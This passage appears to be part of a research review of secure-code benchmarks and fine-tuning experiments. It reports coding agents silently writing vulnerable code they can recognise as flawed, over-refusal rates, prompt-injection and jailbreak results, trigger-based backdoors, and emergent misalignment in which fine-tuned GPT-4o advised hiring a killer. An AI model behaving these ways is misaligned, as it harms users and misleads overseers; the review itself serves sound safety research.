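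The 56% depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode chose. Its 80 tasks cover four. In the spring update, models usually avoided SQL injection, the flaw in the order page above (82% secure), and outdated encryption (86%). They did very badly on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser (15%), and on log injection, where an attacker's text forges entries in a program's records (13%). Four weaknesses like the first two would have given an overall figure above 80%. Veracode also quotes its earlier finding that models were improving on the first two and apparently getting worse on the other two, so the average can stay flat while the results for individual weaknesses change.

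Rates from different audits are even harder to compare. Pearce and colleagues found that 12 of Copilot's 63 completions, or 19%, were open to cross-site scripting, while Veracode's figure for 2026 is 85%. The audits used different tasks and languages, so the gap almost certainly doesn't mean that models became four times worse at this in five years. The auditors may also have judged doubtful cases differently. Pearce and colleagues counted one program as safe because a page template they couldn't see might have cleaned up the user's text. A scanner that treats unseen code as unsafe would flag the same program.

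von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, describe the general problem with scanners. They match code against a library of known bad patterns, so they raise false alarms and miss flaws, and how well they do depends on the language and framework. The alternative is to run the program and attack it. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models had to write the server side of 28 web applications in 14 frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Security experts wrote tests of whether each application worked, and attacks to run against it.

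A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, but a program that withstands every attack may still have flaws that nobody wrote an attack for. The true share of secure programs is therefore at most the measured share. Writing the tests and attacks for one application took an expert about three hours. von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write them and a person check the result, which took about 15 minutes. They used this method to build AutoBaxBench, a successor to BaxBench with 40 new applications. On BaxBench's applications, the generated tests matched or outdid the experts' tests.

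The hardest recent audit of this kind is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, removed the code around each one, and turned each case into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security.

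Six agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but their code both worked and resisted the attacks on far fewer. Claude Fable 5 did best at 25.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7%, Qwen3.8-Max at 22.0%, GLM-5.3 at 21.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 18.0% and Kimi K3 at 16.4%.

In one of these tasks, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a general-purpose parser, which lets a file create almost any kind of object inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same parser and passed.

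Success varied widely by type of weakness. About 34% of attempts produced working, secure code when the danger was a memory error, which a programmer can usually prevent with a local check, but only 0.7% did when the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents avoid flaws as a side effect of writing code well, not by reasoning about possible attacks, and suggest that this may be because the field focuses on training agents to pass tests. Some of these failures were partly due to the instructions, which didn't specify who may see a customer's phone number, a decision the system's owner has to make.

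The same study has unusually direct evidence of inherited flaws. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other agent. This also limits how far the 25% applies to new software, because most of the cases came from published vulnerabilities in public projects and the team favoured difficult ones. The test therefore concentrates on cases where code recalled from memory is likely to be flawed.

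Other audits found both similar and very different rates. *SecureVibeBench* has 105 C and C++ tasks based on historical vulnerabilities. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a result in which the best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of them. But *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, on 48 tasks, and 86.7% of the results were working and secure.

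| Audit | Tasks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearce and colleagues | 89 unfinished programs, Copilot | About 60% without the weakness tested; function not checked |
| Veracode | 80 functions in four languages, more than 100 models | 56% secure on average |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 tasks from real vulnerabilities, six agents | 25.1% working and secure for the best agent |
| *SecureVibeBench* | 105 tasks in C and C++ | 23.8% correct and secure for the best agent |
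| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 48 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 86.7% working and secure |

The gap of more than sixty points between the last row and the two above it probably comes mostly from the choice of tasks rather than from a better model. None of these percentages measures the share of all AI-written code that is safe. Audits are most useful for comparing models, languages or instructions within one test.

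### What the surrounding code does

Veracode's tasks are single functions. In a real project, an agent reads many existing files before it writes anything, and some of those files have security flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how such flaws affect the agent's code by keeping the task fixed and changing only the security of similar code nearby.

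The first test used 96 web applications, each of which an agent had to write in a folder next to other, unrelated applications. On average, three agents wrote working, secure code 7.8 percentage points more often when the neighbouring applications were secure than when they were insecure. The second test used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to consult the surrounding code, and the average gap across five agents was 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code fell from 91% when the surrounding code was secure to 42% when it was insecure. The second sample is small, and the researchers edited the nearby code by hand, but every agent did worse when that code was insecure.

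After three of the agents had written vulnerable code, Sun and colleagues asked them whether it contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers instead asked why the code was written that way, the agents' answers cited similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may not be the real cause, but they are consistent with the controlled comparison. Without a prompt to review their work, the agents rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

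At least for memory errors, then, models can often recognise the flaws but don't check for them while writing code. Adding security knowledge to a model, as the previous section's experiments do, may therefore do little for the safety of its code unless training also changes what it does by default.

### Training for secure code

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), He, Vero and colleagues introduced SafeCoder, an early attempt to change that default. They collected code changes from GitHub that had fixed a vulnerability, which gave them a flawed and a repaired version of each program. In one example, the versions differ only in the length of an encryption key, which is 1,024 bits in the flawed version and the recommended 2,048 in the repaired one. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to write the repaired version and less likely to write the flawed one. It acted only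 on the tokens that differed, about 9% of each program on average, so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid the harmless code around them.

The team mixed these pairs with a much larger set of ordinary instructions to protect the model's other skills. Across six models and 60 test scenarios, the share of outputs that were secure rose from around 60% to around 90%. Scores on tests of whether code works and on tests of general knowledge stayed almost the same. An earlier method, SVEN, forced a trade-off between security and usefulness in models that follow instructions.

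He and colleagues used CodeQL both to confirm that the changes in their training data fixed a vulnerability and to grade the trained models. Some of the thirty-point gain could therefore come from the models learning to write code that CodeQL doesn't flag. Running attacks against the generated code, as BaxBench does, would be a better check.

Asking for secure code in the prompt can now compete with this kind of training. In 2024, He and colleagues found that such requests didn't help much. In 2026, Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 points. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 16 to 17 points with no loss of function, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained just 1.1 points. Newer models seem able to write secure code more often than they do without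 being asked.

Security reminders can also make code less likely to work. With a security instruction, the share of Sonnet 5.5's code that was secure in the 48-task test rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the share that was both barely changed. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports 93.3% for its own system, SecGent, running the same model.

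Newer training work mostly uses reinforcement learning, where the obvious way to get more secure code is to reward security as well as function. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) adds a score for working code to a score from a security scanner. It also gives partial credit to programs that run but produce the wrong answer, because a model that fails every test would otherwise have nothing to learn from. The scanner found no flaws in the small evaluation, so the experiment can't show whether the security score helped.

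*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) argues that scanners are also awkward to use as a source of rewards, because they cover a limited set of weaknesses and languages, run slowly, and often need code that compiles. The paper replaces the scanner with a language model trained to judge whether a piece of code has a given type of weakness. That solves the practical problems, but the detection studies in the previous section suggest that such a model might recognise the kind of code without recognising the flaw. It would then base rewards on what the code resembles rather than on whether it is secure.

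No dataset covers every weakness, so it matters whether such gains extend to weaknesses that the security data didn't include. *RESCUE* (2025) measured this for a related method, which looks up security guidance while the model writes and doesn't retrain it. For weaknesses absent from its collection of guidance, the average gain was 3.9 points. The paper attributes this to similarities between many weaknesses, such as the variants of buffer overflow, and to the wide applicability of general advice. General advice has limits, though. Wu and colleagues' reminder covered every weakness in principle, yet the rate for revealing information to the wrong person stayed near the bottom.

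### The DeepSeek-R1 audit

Training on subjects unrelated to code may also affect how safe a model's code is. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied details about the customer that had no bearing on the code, describing it, for example, as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs.

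CrowdStrike found that 19% of the programs written by DeepSeek's R1 were vulnerable when the prompt gave no details about the customer, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without DeepSeek's filters, so the refusals came from its training.

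The Tibet result may be partly or wholly due to chance. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and collected 250 answers for each, so 27.2% is about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the starting rate. A gap that size could appear by chance for one or two of the 121 descriptions. CrowdStrike's report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure is more persuasive, because chance is unlikely to produce the same effect for several related subjects.

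A language model graded the programs, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than produce a false one. The errors would bias the comparison if the political words also appeared in the code, for instance in a page title, and influenced the grader.

CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned negative associations with these groups, which made it behave badly in general when a prompt mentioned them. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to identify the cause.

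A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers, showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. This is consistent with a cause in R1's training, since the pattern could have passed to the smaller model through those answers. But confirming that political training created the pattern would require comparing two copies of R1, one trained with the political material and one without, and CrowdStrike could download only R1's parameters, not its training examples.

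## Experiments on refusals after fine-tuning

A change in refusals is easier to trace to training than the flaws in R1's code are, because a researcher can download a model that declines harmful requests, fine-tune it, and send both versions the same requests. Most experiments of this kind have found that the fine-tuned version refuses fewer requests, often even when the new training data is harmless.

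### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model gave more harmful responses on average after fine-tuning on public collections of ordinary questions and instructions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount this result in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Fine-tuning is routine, and a travel company that trains a chatbot on its customers' questions has no obvious reason to check whether the chatbot has become more willing to help with fraud.

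Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often makes it comply with more harmful requests, but not always. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on harmless data to make 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, to between 11% and 92%. In the other 54, it rose less or not at all. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. Afterward, one fine-tuned copy offered a plan and another still refused.

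### CyberLLMInstruct

Unlike travel questions, security training data often describes attacks. Researchers at the University of Kent tested its effect with CyberLLMInstruct, a set of 54,928 instruction-response pairs drawn from capture-the-flag challenges, academic papers, industry reports and vulnerability records. Malware accounts for 35% of the pairs, and phishing and other social engineering for 25%. The rest cover topics such as password attacks and intercepting network traffic.

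ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) call this data "pseudo-malicious" in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*. They say it describes malicious actions, including as steps and pseudo-code (an outline of a program that a computer can't run), but contains no working harmful code. For example, a pair might describe in general terms how ransomware spreads through an office network, without including a program that does it.

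The researchers fine-tuned seven open models, from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tested each one before and after. They measured skill with the CyberMetric exam. The best result came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 81.25% to 92.50% on the exam's 80-question version. On the 10,000-question version, the seven models gained 14 points on average.

One study measured the safety of seven models before and after fine-tuning. It used DeepEval, a tool that generates adversarial prompts, and a list of ten risks to AI applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tests covered 25 vulnerabilities, each in 11 disguised forms. One OpenAI model wrote the prompts and another judged the responses. Scores ran from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). After fine-tuning, scores fell for all seven models in all ten risk categories. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt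 injection, which OWASP defines broadly as manipulating a model through its input, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

| Model | CyberMetric accuracy, 10,000 questions | Score against prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 4.8% → 19.2% | 0.88 → 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% → 88.9% | 0.90 → 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.1% → 66.1% | 0.87 → 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0% → 50.8% | 0.92 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% → 88.5% | 0.95 → 0.15 |
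| Gemma 2 9B | 43.3% → 59.8% | 0.80 → 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.1% → 74.8% | 0.85 → 0.20 |

Some of the gain in skill is doubtful. CyberMetric questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Phi 3 Mini scored 4.8% before fine-tuning, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Part of its gain may have come from learning the answer format. The gains of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which started above 70%, are harder to explain this way.

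The fall in safety is too large and consistent to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. The researchers didn't fine-tune a copy of each model on the same amount of unrelated text for comparison. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the descriptions of attacks and how much any fine-tuning of this length would have caused. CyberLLMInstruct also mixes benign and malicious examples, and the team says its results don't show how each kind contributes.

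### A second test, with reworded data

ElZemity and colleagues then repeated the safety tests with garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA that runs fixed sets of prompts. They used the same dataset on three of the earlier models and on a small DeepSeek R1 model. The tests included 14,395 cases in seven of the ten OWASP categories. Garak reports a failure rate, so a higher number is worse here.

The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite every pair in the training data to include warnings about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information, while keeping the technical content. They had first tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, which either refused the task or were impractical to run on so much data. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the four models in the study on the reworded pairs.

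| Model | Prompt injection failures before fine-tuning | After the original data | After the reworded data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

After fine-tuning on the reworded data, all four models failed less often in six of the seven categories than before any fine-tuning. In the seventh, misinformation, Mistral's failure rate rose from 16.0% to 20.8%, compared with 74.6% after fine-tuning on the original data.

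This comparison partly makes up for the missing control in the first study. The two training sets cover the same attacks, so neither the subject alone nor the mere act of fine-tuning can explain why one of them did so much damage. How the examples present the subject seems to matter a great deal. But every reworded answer also demonstrates caution, so the reworded data amounts to extra safety training, which could have offset any harm from the technical content.

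ElZemity and colleagues write that rewording preserves technical usefulness, but they don't report skill scores for the models trained on the reworded data, or how often those models refuse legitimate questions, so the effect on usefulness is unknown. A model that answered every security question with legal warnings instead of help might still score very well on garak. The second test isn't an independent replication, because the same team ran it with the same dataset, but it is evidence that the fall in safety doesn't depend on one testing tool.

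### Smaller changes in other security models

Other experiments with security data found little change, or a change in the opposite direction. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one of the seven models in the first Kent study, on 476 cybersecurity questions and answers. They then tried three automated methods of getting the model to comply with harmful requests. The methods' average success rate rose from 18.8% to 21.7% after fine-tuning, and the model's scores on four general tests barely changed.

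The reported percentages are all consistent with 80 prompts for each method. If that is right, the increase is only seven more successes in 240 attempts. A legal dataset of about the same size produced an identical increase, so the result does not suggest that security content had a special effect.

CyberLLMInstruct is about 115 times as large as the dataset Pandey and colleagues used, and they stopped training early, once the model fitted the data to a set level. Either difference could explain the gap between the two results, and so could the content of the data. The one cybersecurity example that Pandey and colleagues print recommends anti-malware software, which is very different from outlining how to write malware.

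As an earlier section reported, MiST-8B had a higher safe-response rate than Qwen3-8B. Ovadia and colleagues measured this with requests for help with techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, and replaced the benchmark's original judge with one designed to raise fewer false alarms. The rate was higher both before and after the final round of preference tuning, so that round can't be the only reason. The result shows that a developer can build a security model that handles harmful requests safely. But MiST-8B was built on the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had few trained refusals to lose, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer adds security data to a model that has already had safety training.

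### Random variation

All these findings rely on safety scores, which may be unreliable. Fraser and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on general-purpose instruction data. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then sent the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled.

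In the most extreme case, two copies of the same model, trained on the same data for the same length of time, fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. The seed and chance in generating the answers caused this difference of about 40 requests. A single model could also refuse a request on one run and fulfil it on the next, and repeated measurements generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Cao and colleagues found larger differences, with a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26 between their three copies of each model and dataset.

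With variation this large, the 2.9-point increase that Pandey and colleagues report can't be distinguished from no change. But the variation doesn't explain the main finding. In every case that Fraser and colleagues tried with an open model, fine-tuning substantially increased the number of harmful requests the model fulfilled, whatever the seed. In the second Kent study, prompt injection failures averaged over five runs rose by 55 to 64 points in all four models, an increase that chance is very unlikely to produce.

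Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the tool counts a harmless but unusual answer as a failure, it will do so on every run. The automatic judge that Fraser and colleagues used also had a chance-corrected agreement with human labels of 0.81, where 1 is complete agreement. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, and its harmfulness score fell. They suspect OpenAI applies additional safety measures during or after customers' fine-tuning. Results from open models may therefore not hold for commercial ones.

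### Injection, refusal and danger

In security, prompt injection usually means planting instructions in something a model reads on a user's behalf. Suppose a hospital's assistant summarises incoming email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward the patient list. The model fails if it obeys. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so training the model to refuse harmful requests may not help. A model could also reliably ignore instructions in email and still write a phishing message for anyone who asks.

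The Kent tests of prompt injection combine planted instructions, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and harmful requests in disguised text. We can tell from a score of 0.15 that the model became much easier to manipulate, but not which of these failures became more common.

Some of the other categories match their names even less. In the second study, the tests for "data and model poisoning" consist of requests for things like malware and toxic text. The tests for "embedding weaknesses" include questions about prime numbers and connections in a network, which a model can fail by giving a wrong answer. Mistral's failure rate in that category rose from 21.1% to 64.5%. Fine-tuning could have caused a defect other than a loss of refusals, by making the model worse at reasoning or more inclined to give confident answers to questions it couldn't handle.

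A model that refuses fewer requests does not necessarily cause more harm. Fraser and colleagues describe a prompt asking for insults to use on a relative over politics. One fine-tuned model replied with a vague remark about the economy. The benchmark counted the request as fulfilled, but a separate tool rated the reply's toxicity at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ask how to judge a model that agrees to write attack code but produces code that is incomplete or doesn't work.

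The Kent studies do not show that fine-tuning made their models dangerous. Showing that would require running the models' output in a closed environment and comparing the results with what the same person could achieve without the model, and neither study did this. Most of the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the evidence that their skill improved comes from a multiple-choice exam. Some loss of refusals may even be welcome to a security team, and developers sometimes reduce refusals on purpose for vetted users. The Kent results do show that fine-tuning on security data can remove restraint that the original model's developer built in. How much harm follows depends on the model's skill and on who is using it.

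### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities as it learns new ones, as an explanation. To test whether a model has to learn something new to become more harmful, Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in their datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than after training on the original answers, and in one case it fell at first. As the forgetting explanation predicts, the damage came from training on answers that differed from the model's own, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

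It is less clear what a model would be forgetting. It might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less often. Either change would lower the refusal rate, so Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to tell the two apart. They trained the probes on the original models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the end of the user's request and at the last token before the model starts its answer.

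At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before fine-tuning. They classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models whose refusals had weakened, because the readings for those requests had moved towards the readings for harmless ones. The more a model's compliance had risen, the closer together the two sets of readings were.

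Fine-tuning disturbs this second point in general, since a probe for an irrelevant property, request length, also got worse there. But the length readings followed the loss of refusals much less closely than the harmfulness readings did, so the change in the harmfulness readings isn't just a side effect of this general disturbance.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached the same conclusion with a different calculation on Llama 3 8B. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate inside the fine-tuned model, but its tendency to comply increased. This evidence suggests that the models still recognise harmful requests but have partly lost the link between recognising and refusing them. However, a probe can only show that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it.

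Another proposal is that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If a model has learned little more than to open with an apology, a slight change in its opening could undo the refusal. The results of Cao and colleagues fit this idea, since the change appears just as the model is about to produce its first word. But in five of their eight models, the change was already visible halfway through the network's layers, well before the final step that selects the word. None of these studies tested the idea directly by comparing models whose safety training reached further into the answer with models whose training didn't.

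The last explanation concerns how similar the safety data is to the later task data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, tested this by safety-training copies of a Llama 2 base model on different parts of one dataset. Some copies were trained on safety examples that resembled the later task, and others on examples that didn't. After fine-tuning on the task, the copies whose safety training resembled it were easier to attack, by up to 10.33%. The paper's interpretation is that these copies learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples, and that the later training overwrote what they had learned.

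This is a good design because it varies the safety training and holds the later fine-tuning constant. But results differ so much between seeds that an effect of around 10% isn't convincing without repeated training runs. The experiment also used general tasks. Security data would be a more demanding test, because legitimate questions and harmful requests often look alike in that field.

All three explanations could be true at once. Shallow training would make refusals easy to forget, and similarity might determine which refusals go first.

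### Ways to keep refusals, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the new training data. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by mostly the same team as *DataShield*, tested this on three models and seven ordinary tasks, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. It measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

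For Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning on the tasks alone gave an average rate of 20.2%. Adding randomly chosen examples from one public safety dataset cut it to 7.5%, but examples from another raised it to 59.2%. The first dataset also lowered the rate for the other two models, and the second raised it. The researchers blame the increase on low-quality examples in the second dataset. When they instead selected refusals to requests that the model had handled badly, the rate for Llama 3 fell to 4.3% with the first dataset and 13.7% with the second. Accuracy on the tasks generally changed by no more than about two points. But in a further test, safer models usually refused harmless requests more often.

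Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, worked out mathematically when this remedy must reduce skill. In their analysis, training minimises a combined quantity:

task loss + λ × safety loss

Each loss measures how poorly the model predicts the answers in one of the two datasets, and λ is the weight given to safety. They prove that the shortfall in skill is at most λ times a sum over the prompts that appear in both datasets. A shared prompt adds more to the sum when it appears more often in the safety data and when its answers in the two datasets disagree more.

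If the task data contains an answer to a question and the safety data contains a refusal, the model can't satisfy both, and a larger λ favours the refusal. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero and safety need not reduce task performance, at least for a model flexible enough to learn both. A developer who wants a model to write poetry may get close to this, but a developer of security models probably can't, because a question about how an exploit works could belong in either dataset.

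A second remedy limits how far fine-tuning can move the model's parameters from their original values. Chen and colleagues prove that any added loss of safety is then at most the permitted distance multiplied by a measure of how sensitive safety is to small changes in the model. A tighter limit gives more protection but leaves less room to learn. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, this method hindered learning of the new task more than adding safety data did. The experiments illustrate the mathematics but provide little evidence about refusals, because the "safety" data was a general instruction set and the researchers measured how well the model still fitted it.

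The third remedy comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without it forgetting what it learned earlier. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the first task. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on several harmless tasks using six continual-learning methods. Their results for Python programming are the most relevant to security.

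| Method | What it does | Attack success rate | Programming problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing to protect safety | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| A-GEM | Corrects updates that would worsen results on stored safety examples | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays stored safety examples, with a step that discards unimportant information | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Dark Experience Replay | Replays stored examples and keeps the model's outputs on them close to the original ones | 0.5% | 18.9% |
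| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps the model's internal state on the new data close to the original one | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | Merges the changes from safety training and task training afterwards | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for safety | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The three methods that store safety examples did best. On a test of 164 problems, the model trained with Dark Experience Replay solved three fewer than the one given ordinary fine-tuning, while the model trained with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which restricts the parameters directly, solved 20 fewer. Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to forgetting, but the success of the methods that store examples is weak evidence for that, because practising refusals during fine-tuning should help whatever the cause.

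The more serious drawback is over-refusal, which the table doesn't show. Alssum and colleagues measured it in a harder version of the experiment, where some of the programming data was harmful. They asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model refused 0.9% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.1% with Dark Experience Replay, and 2.1% with Learning without Forgetting. But in a test on another task, the protection from Learning without Forgetting collapsed when the share of harmful data increased.

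Security analysts spend much of their day on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how a piece of ransomware disables backups or what a stolen password would give access to. A model that refuses one in six of these questions could do well in both columns of the table and still be a poor assistant for analysts.

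## Experiments on insecure code and wider misbehaviour

Weaker refusals matter only when someone makes a harmful request, but fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless requests. In the best-known example, researchers trained a model to write vulnerable code, and it began giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves harmfully in ways its developers didn't intend, whatever the user wants.

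### The original experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published the experiment in Nature as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, about a year after releasing a first version online. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with ordinary code without mentioning security, and the answer is code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. For example, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function in the answer copies the file but then lets every user of the computer change it.

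The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code. After fine-tuning, it did so on more than 80% of coding tasks it had not seen in training. Researchers then asked both models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The original never gave misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time. It suggested that a bored user try the expired medicines in the bathroom cabinet, and that a user tired of their husband hire a killer.

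GPT-4o graded the answers for harm, and a similar check excluded incoherent answers from the 20% figure. But the researchers selected the eight questions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use. The fine-tuned models also did markedly worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on Machiavelli, which tests whether it breaks ethical norms in social situations.

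### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues compared these models with several others.

| Comparison | Result | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure answers to the same coding requests | No similar misbehaviour | That fine-tuning on this kind of task is enough by itself |
| Training to comply with harmful requests | More compliance, without the same broad misbehaviour | That the effect is only a loss of refusals |
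| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | No similar misbehaviour on the standard questions | That the insecure code is enough by itself |
| Training that ties the behaviour to a trigger, such as a specific word | Misbehaviour only when the trigger is present | That good answers in ordinary tests prove a model is safe |

In the second comparison, the models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones, while the models trained to comply did the reverse. A test that only counts refusals could therefore pass a model that recommends a contract killing in reply to an innocent question, and the eight questions could pass a model that writes malware on request.

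### The security-class control

Defenders need vulnerable code to teach a model to find flaws, repair them or explain them to students. If such code reliably made a model malicious, all of these datasets would be suspect. The security-class control kept the answers the same and changed only the requests, and its results suggested that the code is acceptable if the request gives a legitimate reason for it.

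Betley and colleagues propose that the intent behind the assistant's answers explains the difference. An assistant that inserts a flaw into someone's program without saying so is acting badly, but one that gives a teacher a flawed example is not. One of Nature's referees suggested in the published *Peer Review File* that the classroom wording might instead be a strong cue that stops the behaviour from spreading to other contexts, without any judgement of intent.

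Later results make the control less reassuring. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1 on the same security-class data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, as before, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers added wording that resembled the classroom requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone wasn't responsible. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

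This fits the referee's explanation better than the one about intent. If GPT-4.1 had learned that it was helping a teacher, malicious answers should have been least likely with the classroom wording. Instead, it seems to have learned some of the misbehaviour and associated it with that wording.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found misbehaviour even without such cues. Its models trained on security-class data gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.3% for those trained on unexplained insecure code and 0% for the untouched model. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this doesn't show that the security-class data is worse. Those models' answers also became less coherent, which suggests some of the harm may come from general damage to the model. A stated purpose still looks worth including because it made a large difference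 in GPT-4o, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned.

### Why narrow training might have broad effects

It isn't obvious why training that makes insecure code more likely should also make bad medical advice more likely.

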